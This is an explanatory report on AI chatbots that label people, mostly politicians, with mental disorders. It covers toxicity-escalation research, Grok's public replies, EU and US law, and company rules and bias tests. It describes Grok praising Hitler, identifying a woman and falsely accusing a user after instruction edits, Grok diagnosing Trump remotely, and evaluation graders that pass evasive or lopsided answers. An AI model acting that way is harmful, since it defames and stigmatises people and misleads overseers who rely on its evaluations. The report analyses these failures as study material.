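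Magu and colleagues analysed 190,599 texts in 15,401 chains, all generated by one model, Mistral 7B. They extracted the names of the groups under attack and linked two groups whenever one appeared in the text immediately after the other. The resulting network had 24,184 groups, of which 195 were defined by mental health, such as "people with bipolar disorder". These were 0.8 per cent of the groups but accounted for 2 per cent of the links, counting repeated links each time.

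| Measure | Mental health groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of links, counting repeats | 952 | 371 |
| Closeness (higher means fewer steps from other groups) | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| PageRank (how often a random walk through the network arrives) | 0.000083 | 0.000041 |

An attack on almost any group could therefore reach people with mental disorders in relatively few steps. It also tended to remain on these groups, because three-quarters of them belonged to two tight clusters, one of clinical names and one of general phrases such as "people with mental health issues".

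The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much mental health groups differed from the others, because the average group in the network was obscure. Most of the 24,184 names were rare, and the 2,500 most common accounted for 92 per cent of all mentions. The researchers also reported that the language grew harsher once mental health groups appeared. The share of targets described as inferior or deserving of discrimination was 70 percentage points higher than at the start of the chain. But every step had asked for more toxicity, so any group that appeared late would probably have received harsher treatment. A fairer test would compare mental health groups with other groups that first appeared at the same step.

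Mistral 7B is a small model that its developer has long since replaced. Few people ask a chatbot to be as toxic as possible, but users do ask for milder versions of this. Someone drafting a post about a senator may ask for it to be funnier, then sharper, then "really brutal". Each request changes the draft only a little, but a model that checks only the latest change could end up calling the senator a psychotic who belongs in an institution. The model should reread the whole draft. It can make criticism of the senator's votes as sharp as the user likes without diagnosing the senator.

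### What people ask Grok to do on X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, often answers in public, unlike most chatbots. An X user can tag @grok under somebody else's post without that person's consent, and the reply appears in the thread.

Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, collected 41,735 English-language interactions between August and November 2025. Grok answered about 62 per cent of the posts that tagged it. Just over half of the interactions involved a request for information, 22 per cent a request to check a fact and 19 per cent a request to support the user's argument, and one interaction could belong to several categories. About 37 per cent of the conversations centred on politics. The researchers also had a model assign each interaction to one of ten roles:

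| Role | Share | What users typically wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.6% | Information or an explanation |
| Advocate | 19.4% | Support for their side of an argument |
| Adversary | 12.2% | To dispute something Grok had written |
| Truth Arbiter | 11.2% | A ruling on a contested claim |
| Creative Partner | 7.4% | Jokes, stories or role play |
| Platform Guardian | 5.3% | A correction or a rebuke to another user |
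| Stooge | 5.0% | To attack Grok as biased or controlled |
| Platform Insider | 3.0% | Information about X or its users |
| Research Subject | 1.4% | Answers about Grok itself |
| Advisor | 0.6% | Advice or an opinion |

Someone who tags Grok to ask "Isn't this guy delusional?" is using it as an Advocate. This role was most common among users whose profiles were about political conflict, at 31 per cent. Mei and colleagues found little flattery in Grok's replies and many cases where it defended its earlier answer. But Grok usually complied when users asked it to reproach someone for hateful or toxic posts.

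Most of Grok's replies reached few people. After 48 hours, half had 20 views or fewer, the average was 147, and three-quarters had no likes. The posts that began the conversations had a median of 39,304 views. Users often tagged Grok deep in a thread, hours after most readers had left. xAI has released newer versions of Grok since the study, so both its behaviour and its audience may have changed.

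### The July 2025 instruction change

A chatbot receives standing instructions from its developer, called a system prompt, along with every user's message. xAI changed Grok's system prompt over the weekend of 4 July 2025. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), the new prompt told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. By 8 July Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". In a thread described in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), it claimed to identify a woman from a screenshot, tagged an X account and accused its user of celebrating children's deaths in the Texas floods. xAI temporarily took Grok offline, and many of the posts were later deleted.

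A few days later the @grok account published an explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The account said experiments had traced the behaviour to three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people, another to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to the account, these lines together led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. The explanation emphasises imitation more than the early news reports did, and Musk similarly said that Grok had been too eager to please.

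The July posts were antisemitic and political, and none of the reported examples was a diagnosis. But the same instructions would be dangerous in a thread where ten people have already called someone a psycho, because a model that matches their tone would do so too. The change also affected conversations unrelated to one another. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond. Two months earlier, another edit, which xAI called unauthorized, had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball.

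### Documented diagnoses

In July 2025 an X user posted a clip of Trump telling a story about meeting Japanese carmakers, and another user told Grok to act as a world-class clinical psychologist and diagnose Trump from it. Latin Times (2025) reported that Grok replied that his "symptoms align with frontotemporal dementia and malignant narcissism". It added that remote diagnoses are speculative and that a full evaluation is needed.

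That caveat is correct, but Grok gave it after naming two conditions. The first is a brain disease that doctors investigate with scans and cognitive tests, and the second, malignant narcissism, is not a diagnosis in the DSM. Grok also said it had drawn on Trump's family history and on the views of John Gartner and Mary Trump, both prominent critics of the president. The clip therefore contributed little to the reply, which mostly restated what some of his opponents already believed.

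A general answer about a condition can also be used to suggest that a particular person has it. In August 2025 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, asked Grok whether people with dementia "repeat false things over and over again". Grok's reply was that they can, because they may fill gaps in memory with false recollections or become fixed on one idea. The reply did not mention President Trump, but Newsom posted a screenshot of it in response to a clip of Trump attacking him over water supplies. The Independent reported this under the headline *Gavin Newsom trolls Trump with Grok post suggesting he has dementia*, which treats the general statement as a suggestion about Trump.

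Many people with dementia repeat false statements, but dementia can't be inferred from the habit because most people who have it are not ill in this way. Politicians of every party repeat claims because repetition persuades. Grok could have prevented some of the misuse by adding one sentence saying that repetition alone is not a sign of dementia. IBTimes UK's *Gavin Newsom Alleges Donald Trump Needs 'Intervention' And Is 'Physically In Decline'* reported that Newsom used the question again in November after Trump criticized him on Fox News.

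Both cases concern Trump, perhaps only because journalists notice what a chatbot writes about a president. They cannot show whether Grok diagnoses one party's politicians more readily, or how often it diagnoses ordinary users. Grok was still criticizing prominent people in November 2026, though in this case on moral rather than clinical grounds. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it criticized Musk for the people he associates with on X.

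No published study appears to have measured how often Grok assigns disorders to people. Researchers could measure this by running an automatic classifier over a large sample of its replies and having clinicians check the results. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) offers a benchmark for testing such classifiers. The sample would have to be larger than the 41,735 interactions Mei and colleagues collected, which would include only about four diagnoses if one reply in 10,000 contained one.

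### Does scale make it worse?

During the Mei study, Grok posted an average of about 13,100 replies an hour, or 314,000 a day. At a hypothetical rate of one in 10,000, replies that assigned a disorder to someone would number about 31 a day and 11,500 a year, which shows how rare behaviour adds up. At the average of 147 views per reply, each day's labels would receive about 4,600 views in total.

People write far more of this material without help from a language model. For *Investigation of Carers' Perspectives of Dementia Misconceptions on Twitter*, Hudson, Jansli and colleagues (2022) collected 12,507 tweets containing negative terms about dementia, such as "demented" and "senile", over about four days in February 2020. That is roughly 3,000 a day for one condition alone, a hundred times Grok's supposed output. Working with carers of people with dementia, the researchers examined 863 tweets,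 most of which the carers had judged negative. They found that 54 per cent insulted politicians, most often Trump and Nancy Pelosi, but frequently Biden too. Given that volume, a few dozen little-read replies would hardly change how the public sees dementia.

If a bad edit to Grok's instructions raised the rate from one reply in 10,000 to one in 100, Grok would produce about 3,100 labels a day and match the human total overnight. Thousands of people can't change their habits that quickly, and when they insult politicians they at least contradict one another. A single model might use much the same wording everywhere and favour the same side each time. However, xAI could remove most of Grok's labels with one edit, while nobody can do the same for labels written by X's users.

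Views of the original reply also understate its reach, because people can copy it. Governor Newsom's screenshot reached his followers and then the newspapers, and he was still using the question months later. An insult from an ordinary account would probably not have made the news, but a chatbot's answer looks like an outside opinion. Not everyone accepts it as one, since many users told Grok that it was biased, censored or controlled by Musk. When Mei and colleagues looked for the replies again after 48 hours, 15 per cent could no longer be retrieved, usually because the user had deleted the post that prompted them.

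One more psychiatric label among thousands makes little difference to a senator, and the stronger reason for restraint is the effect on people who have the condition. A private person can be harmed even when few people see the reply. If a teacher posts about a school board election and a stranger asks Grok whether she is delusional, a reply seen by twenty people may harm her if some of them are her pupils' parents. Grok could check what she wrote about the election and leave her mental health out of the reply.

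## Law on inferred health data, defamation and machines posing as clinicians

Suppose the user with the thirty posts lives in Hamburg, gives a chatbot his brother-in-law's full name, and receives the answer "narcissistic personality disorder". European data protection law treats both the posts and the answer as sensitive information. The answer may also be defamatory. Several American states restrict AI systems that pose as clinicians, but little in those laws covers remarks about a third person.

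### Political opinions in, health data out

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable people. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions or concern health, unless an exception applies. "Processing" covers almost anything a computer does with data, including generating a reply. A request to diagnose an identifiable person from their political views uses political data to produce health data, so the company behind the chatbot needs an exception for each, plus one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6.

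One exception covers data "manifestly made public" by the person it describes. It probably covers the election posts if the brother-in-law wrote them on an open account, but not if he shared them only with friends. It does not cover the inferred disorder, because he never said publicly that he had one. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who sued Meta, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising. By the same reasoning, a senator who has talked publicly about a past depression has not agreed to inferences about the rest of his mental health.

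The court ruled on inferred data in 2022 in case C-184/20, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required certain officials' declarations of private interests to be published online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The court therefore applied Article 9. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, reads the judgment as covering any data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

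"Narcissistic personality disorder" is information about health on any reading, so the 2022 judgment matters more when a model avoids naming a disorder. If the model matches the brother-in-law's posts to the nine diagnostic criteria one by one, a reader can deduce the diagnosis. The company could object that thirty posts don't support as safe a deduction as a partner's name does. But in 2023, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, the court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A wrong diagnosis may also breach the GDPR's separate accuracy requirement for personal data.

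Taken literally, this would stop a chatbot from discussing the illness of anyone who hadn't consented, including a user's mother before an operation. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". The Court of Justice eased a similar problem for search engines in 2019, when it held that they must comply with Article 9 within the limits of their powers, generally after the affected person complains. A chatbot company could ask for the same treatment, but its case would be weaker because a search engine links to what others have written, while the model created the diagnosis of the brother-in-law.

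In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. Under the Commission's draft, developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found, or at least prevent the model from using them in its outputs. An exception with those conditions would hardly allow a model to answer with a diagnosis. In comments that the Council of the EU collected in March 2026, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

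The GDPR changes were still pending in June 2026, when Truth on the Market reported that the package's two halves had "diverged sharply". On 7 May, negotiators had provisionally agreed the other half, which amends the EU's AI Act. Parliament backed it by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. These amendments allow some use of sensitive data to detect bias, which could help a developer check whether a classifier wrongly flags one party's supporters more often than the other's.

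### The AI Act's ban on biometric categorization

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has banned certain systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their political opinions, race, religion, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data, such as facial images or fingerprints, come from the technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. A camera system that used the faces of passers-by to guess how they vote would be illegal.

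The brother-in-law's posts are not biometric data, because the model reads what he wrote and measures nothing about his body. The ban also covers inferences about politics but not health, and the user already knows the brother-in-law's politics and is asking about his health. Even a system that guessed someone's party from their vocabulary would fall outside this ban, though the GDPR would still apply.

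Another part of Article 5, which can apply to text, prohibits some social scoring. It covers systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or inferred personality, when the score leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated setting. A landlord who scored applicants' "stability" from years of political posts and rejected the low scorers could break that rule, but a user who asks one question about a relative almost certainly does not.

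### When a diagnosis is a statement of fact

Defamation generally requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Calling a man a "psycho" during an argument is usually an insult, which nobody can prove false. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that calling a statement an opinion does not protect it if it implies a fact that can be proved false. "In my opinion he has schizophrenia" can therefore be defamatory, particularly if it suggests that the speaker knows something the listener does not.

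German courts use a similar test. In *Resozialisierungsinteresse und Berichterstattung über lange zurückliegende Straftaten* (2025), a ruling on press coverage of old crimes, the Munich regional court LG München I interprets words as a reasonable audience would understand them in context. It treats a statement that mixes fact and judgment as opinion if the judgment dominates. In a dispute about a place on an electoral list, LG München I (2026) classed a statement as factual because evidence could settle whether it was true.

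By these tests, "he meets seven of the nine criteria for narcissistic personality disorder" looks like a statement of fact, because it claims to apply a medical standard and an examination could contradict it. "These posts sound terribly self-important" is opinion if the posts are quoted, since readers can judge for themselves. A defendant could argue that psychiatrists disagree too much for any diagnosis to be provably false, but that argument fails if the model invents a history, such as "he was hospitalized twice", which is either true or false. The "two nervous breakdowns" that *Fact* magazine alleged in its letter about Barry Goldwater were the same kind of claim.

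In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to someone other than its subject, so even a private reply to the user about the brother-in-law can count as publication.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

No court appears to have ruled on a chatbot's diagnosis of a third person. The decided cases concern invented crimes, frauds and funding.

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew that ChatGPT invented things, and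 found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

The court also found neither negligence nor actual malice, the knowing or reckless falsehood that Goldwater had to prove against Ginzburg. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make mistakes, and the court replied that this reasoning would make developers liable for every error, however careful they were. Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the case as so weak that it offers only limited guidance.

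The brother-in-law would have a better case on the first ground. Riehl could look up the lawsuit, but the user has no way to check whether his relative has a personality disorder. The user also asked because he already suspected something like it. As a private person, the brother-in-law would usually have to prove only negligence, while a senator would have to prove actual malice.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. They settled that August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. In October he sued Google over 22 statements, including false accusations of rape and a fictitious criminal record. The Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss that suit on 24 July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

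Google relied on *Walters*, but the Delaware judge noted that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas she couldn't yet tell which warnings Google had shown to whom. Delaware law also does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement. Starbuck said he had complained repeatedly, including in two notices to Google's legal department before the first of the 22 statements. If the responsible employees knew of the falsehoods and did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice.

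The ruling shows only that Starbuck's claims are legally possible. Some of them rest on the chatbot's statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this theory of malice "sensational", a word the judge also used. A model that invents convictions can also invent a user count or an admission of bias, so Starbuck will need records or testimony from Google. The case now moves to evidence gathering.

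James Keene, a former prisoner who helped the FBI, is suing Google in Illinois because its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving a life sentence for murder. *Google* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Google argued ordinary users would not take the summaries as fact because of their disclaimers. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a report from a little-known site, says that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in September and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. A third suit against Google has gone back to a Minnesota state court because Google missed a deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*.

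German claimants have won court orders over false statements generated by AI. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported that in September 2025 a Hamburg court temporarily barred xAI from repeating Grok's false claim that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. In May 2026 LG München I (2026) ordered Google to stop linking two publishing companies to scams, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, after an AI summary mixed them up with other firms. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and was liable only after notice of an obvious violation, but the court held that the summary was Google's own content. According to ASIS International, the court thought a warning to check the answer was not enough, and Google said it would appeal.

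The judges also gave the summary less protection as free expression. They described an AI statement as "the result of an algorithm", not an expression of anyone's acquired conviction, according to a translation in PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know information generated with AI should not be blindly trusted*. In Germany, a company might therefore struggle to defend a diagnosis by calling it the model's opinion.

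German and American courts differ partly because the claimants sought different remedies. A German claimant can get an order against a false statement without proving fault, but Walters, Starbuck and Keene had to prove fault to win damages.

A Berlin court took a different approach four days after the Munich judgment. It rejected a perfume company's trademark claim because Google's summaries largely repeated the search results and linked each statement to a source, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). Trademark and defamation law apply different tests, but the two rulings suggest that a model resembles a search service when it reports, with links, which clinicians have questioned a senator's health, and an author when it composes its own diagnosis. Attribution isn't a complete defence, because repeating someone else's defamatory claim can itself be defamatory.

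### State laws on AI posing as clinicians

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI systems from using words in a system's advertising or operation that suggest a licensed human professional is providing its "care, advice, reports, or assessments". They also may not use titles that state law reserves for licence holders. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the professional licensing boards enforce the law.

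The statute regulates claims to hold a licence, regardless of whom the assessment is about. A model that writes "As a licensed psychologist, I find that he has narcissistic personality disorder" could violate it, even if the user had told the model to play a psychologist, because the law has no general exception for role play. Writing "He sounds self-absorbed" does not violate it. A model can avoid the problem by not claiming to be licensed, but this does not make its diagnosis more accurate.

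Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions or mental states. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

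The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health". A casual remark about a brother-in-law is not therapy, but the word "diagnose" leaves some borderline cases unclear. An app that sold psychological diagnoses of customers' relatives might fit the definition, since "an individual" need not be the customer. But one could argue that the legislature wanted to protect people who seek treatment, which the relative has not done.

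### Duties of developers, deployers and users

A developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a service, and one company often does both.

| Law | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Needs a legal basis for training and for any chatbot it runs, and must handle requests for correction or erasure | Has the same duties when it decides why and how to use the data | Exempt for purely personal use, but usually not after posting the result publicly |
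| AI Act, Article 5 | May not sell a banned system | May not use one | Exempt for personal, non-professional use |
| Defamation | May be liable for the output of a chatbot it runs | May be liable for what its service publishes | May be liable for repeating the claim |
| California AB 489 | May not imply that the system is a licensed clinician | Same | No duty |
| Illinois act | May not offer AI therapy to the public | Same, with further limits for licensed therapists | No duty unless offering therapy to others |

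The user's legal position changes most when he posts a screenshot. In Hamburg he would probably lose the GDPR's exemption for personal use, and his brother-in-law could sue him directly. In the United States he might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services and their users from liability for information that someone else provided. But he chose the posts, asked what was wrong with the man and published the answer, so a court could decide that he helped create it.

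## What AI companies' published rules say and how even-handedness is tested

The law lets AI companies decide how their models handle most private requests for a diagnosis. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents on how their models should behave, and both test whether the models treat the political left and right alike. A model that called both sides mentally ill could still get a perfect score for even-handedness on Anthropic's test.

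### OpenAI's rules and who can change them

The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* assigns each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule. Companies that build products on the model can change a "developer" rule, and users can change a "user" rule by explicitly asking. A user-level rule is therefore only a default, and people who want a model to diagnose a senator usually ask for that explicitly.

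| Rule | Level | Bearing on a request for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No hateful content about protected groups | Root | Names disability but not political affiliation |
| No private or sensitive information about people | Root | May cover a health condition, with more room for public figures |
| Limited work on text the user supplies | Root | Allows summarizing and classifying posts |
| The same standards in similar situations | Root | Requires equal treatment of left and right |
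| No manipulation of a particular person's political views | Root | Bars using someone's weaknesses to change his vote |
| Information without regulated advice | Developer | Bars a definitive medical verdict |
| No gratuitous abuse | User | Lets a user request insults |
| An objective point of view | User | Lets a user request a one-sided argument |
| No diagnoses in mental health conversations | User | Mainly concerns users' own problems |

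OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. The December 2025 update added principles for teenage users. The 18 August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both August changes are relevant to a loaded question such as "What's wrong with him?" OpenAI's summaries list no change to the rules in the table.

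No rule in the October edition expressly covers diagnosing an absent person. The closest guidance is an example in which a user feels faint on standing up and asks "what's wrong with me?" OpenAI counts "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation, although that is the typical cause. It prefers a reply that explains the likely cause and says when to see a doctor. If a model shouldn't flatly diagnose a user who describes his own symptoms, it has even less reason to diagnose someone else from their posts. Users can't switch off the rule against flat diagnoses, but a company that builds a product on the model can.

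In its overview of risks, OpenAI also mentions a model sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person that then spreads on social media. A screenshot of a false diagnosis fits this description well. But OpenAI gives the scenario as an example of an error to reduce, and the overview contains no instruction on when to decline.

### Where the rules point in different directions

OpenAI's list of protected groups ends in "etc.", so it could include political groups such as the liberals in the prompt, but the company doesn't protect every group. In its examples, the model refuses to write a flatmate advertisement that excludes white people and agrees to write one that excludes parents. Supporters of a party could be treated either way. The model doesn't have to decide whether liberals are protected, because disability is on the list and a reply that uses mental illness as an insult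 may demean people with disabilities.

OpenAI generally allows requests for one-sided arguments, and one of its examples is an argument that Stalin was a good leader. A model can make that argument from true facts about industrialization, which the reader can weigh against the death toll. But it would have to misrepresent the evidence to argue that liberals as a group are ill, even if a user asked for a one-sided argument. It could instead use real surveys to write a one-sided case that liberal beliefs make people unhappy, without calling anyone sick. OpenAI allows more in satire, where the model can invent statistics if a user asks for a spoof and nobody expects the truth.

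OpenAI's rule on abuse, as written, allows a user to ask for harsh jokes about the senator's speeches. Its example of acceptable mockery is a short, balding professor who asks the model to roast him, so he has consented, while the senator has not. The rule on privacy is unclear. Its examples are phone numbers and home addresses, which are existing facts that someone could look up, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether a guessed illness counts as sensitive information. The cautious reading is that it does, because a correct guess exposes as much as a leaked record and a wrong one may do more damage.

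OpenAI lets the model translate, summarize or classify text that a user pastes in, even if it is sensitive, because the user already has it. This exception covers only material drawn from the user's own input, so it doesn't extend to sorting the brother-in-law's posts by disorder, even though that could be called classification. The label "narcissistic personality disorder" adds a claim about the man that none of the posts contains, whereas "angry" or "about immigration" only describes a post.

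The user's purpose can matter too. Under OpenAI's published rules, its model should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. A request to find a brother-in-law's psychological weak points before an election is much the same.

Together, these rules favour discussing the evidence and withholding the diagnosis. But their examples are about phone numbers, dizziness and flatmates, so a model has to infer how they apply here, and it could easily give more weight to the permission to insult or classify. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by adding one example about a politician.

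### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company relies more on the model's judgment and less on detailed rules than OpenAI does. It asks Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum, to prefer neutral terms and generally to keep unsolicited political opinions to itself. It also asks Claude to be no more confident than the evidence allows and to weigh privacy, among other values, against being helpful.

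These principles mostly lead to the same response to a diagnosis request, since a confident diagnosis from speeches is badly calibrated whichever party the senator belongs to. They conflict when a user says, "I know you can't diagnose him, just give me your honest percentage." Anthropic wants Claude to be forthright and not to use vague answers to avoid a question. But a percentage would imply precision that nobody has, so the forthright answer is that speeches don't provide enough evidence to give one.

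The constitution also suggests imagining that a thousand different people have sent the same message, and choosing the reply that works best for all of them. If a thousand people ask whether a senator has narcissistic personality disorder, many will be curious voters, some will have a narcissistic parent and want to understand the term, and some will want a verdict to screenshot. Explaining the disorder and what the public record can show would help the first two groups, while a verdict would mainly help the third.

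Anthropic also publishes Claude's system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had rewritten it to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric and to require neutral terminology. Claude should also be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its supporters would accept the description as their own. The neutral terminology requirement would rule out "Trump derangement syndrome" as a plain description of the president's critics, but it would still allow "narcissistic personality disorder", a standard medical term, even when Claude has no evidence for applying it.

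Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, states that Claude is "not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition". That sentence introduces tests about suicide and self-harm. It describes the product's intended use and contains no instruction to Claude about diagnosing a user's relatives or a senator.

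Companies that build products on Claude write their own system prompts. In the June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic encouraged them to copy its wording on even-handedness or use something similar, but didn't require it. A few sentences of instructions can change a model's behavior a lot, as in July 2025, when such instructions made Grok imitate hateful threads.

### How a paired-prompt test works

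In a paired-prompt test, a model gets the same request about two opposed political sides, and a grader compares the answers. A tester might ask for the best case for stricter gun laws in one prompt and the best case for looser ones in the other. The test measures whether the model makes the same effort for both, so neither answer has to be neutral.

Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as writing a humorous story or trying to convince the user. There is presumably one pair for each combination of topic and task. Another Claude model grades the answers on three measures: whether the two answers engage with their prompts in comparable depth and quality (even-handedness), whether an answer acknowledges opposing views, and whether the model refuses.

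| Model | Reported | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | November 2025 | 66% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | November 2025 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | November 2025 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 97% |
| Claude Mythos 5, no system prompt | September 2026 | 94.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, no system prompt | September 2026 | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 99% |

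The 2025 scores come from Fortune and the September scores from Anthropic. The October figure is also Anthropic's, as reported in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial in The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. Anthropic has revised the test over time, so small differences between scores from different dates mean little. It has also introduced newer models, most recently in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

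Mythos 5.1's score of 98.3 per cent implies that it failed about 23 of the 1,350 pairs, compared with about 69 for Mythos 5. Anthropic says the improvement came in humorous stories that argue a political position and in requests to convince the user. The humorous stories are relevant to diagnosis because people often use clinical words about politicians as jokes. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent, so the improvement did not come from declining more often.

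An average over so many topics can hide a weakness in one of them. If 20 of the 1,350 pairs contained requests for a diagnosis, a model could fail all 20 and still score 98.5 per cent.

The Stochastic Parrot ran its own smaller test, with 36 pairs and a grader from outside Anthropic. The grader found Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. When the site repeated some of the prompts, it found stronger evidence of lopsided answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than in the one Claude pair it retested. With only 36 pairs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90 per cent, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's figure of 99 per cent.

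### A model as the grader

Using Claude to grade Claude is cheap and consistent, but the grader may share the habits of the model it grades and so score a phrase that favours one side as neutral. Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4.

Anthropic staff read the answers on which the two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed. GPT-5 had passed some pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for instance by saying that the issue was complex and people disagreed. It had also passed some pairs in which one side got a much better argument. Claude had failed both kinds of pair. Anthropic couldn't align the graders exactly because it took Claude's verdicts from next-word probabilities and GPT-5's from written answers.

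This disagreement would matter for diagnosis prompts. Suppose a model answers "Explain why conservatives are mentally ill" with five paragraphs of psychology, but answers the same question about liberals with "mental health is a complex topic". A grader with GPT-5's habits might call the pair even-handed because both replies are polite. A grader applying Claude's stricter standard would probably catch the difference, but it would pass the pair if both groups got five paragraphs. Under the grading instructions, the test is whether the answers are comparable in substance and quality, and two equally well-written false diagnoses would meet it.

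### OpenAI's bias evaluation and SpecEval

OpenAI took a different approach in October 2025, when it published an evaluation with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A model graded each reply for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view on political grounds ("user invalidation");
- taking up and intensifying the user's political position ("user escalation");
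- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side and neglecting the other;
- refusing to engage with a political question for no good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. The rate among replies about politics must be higher, since most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes and homework.

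Because OpenAI grades each reply separately, its method can catch some mistakes that a comparison would miss. A model that tells an angry user "Yes, they're all deranged" is escalating, even if it would agree equally with someone from the other party. A model dismisses the user's view if it suggests that their hatred of a president is a syndrome. But both measures concern how the model treats the user. A calm, well-hedged paragraph concluding that a senator probably has a personality disorder might do well on all five of OpenAI's measures, particularly if the user asked about him in neutral words.

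*SpecEval* (2025) tested more broadly whether models follow the rules their makers publish. The researchers split companies' rules into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and used models to judge the replies. They audited 16 models from six developers. Their main test was whether a company's model follows the company's own rules as judged by another of its models, which is about the most lenient standard available. They still found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent.

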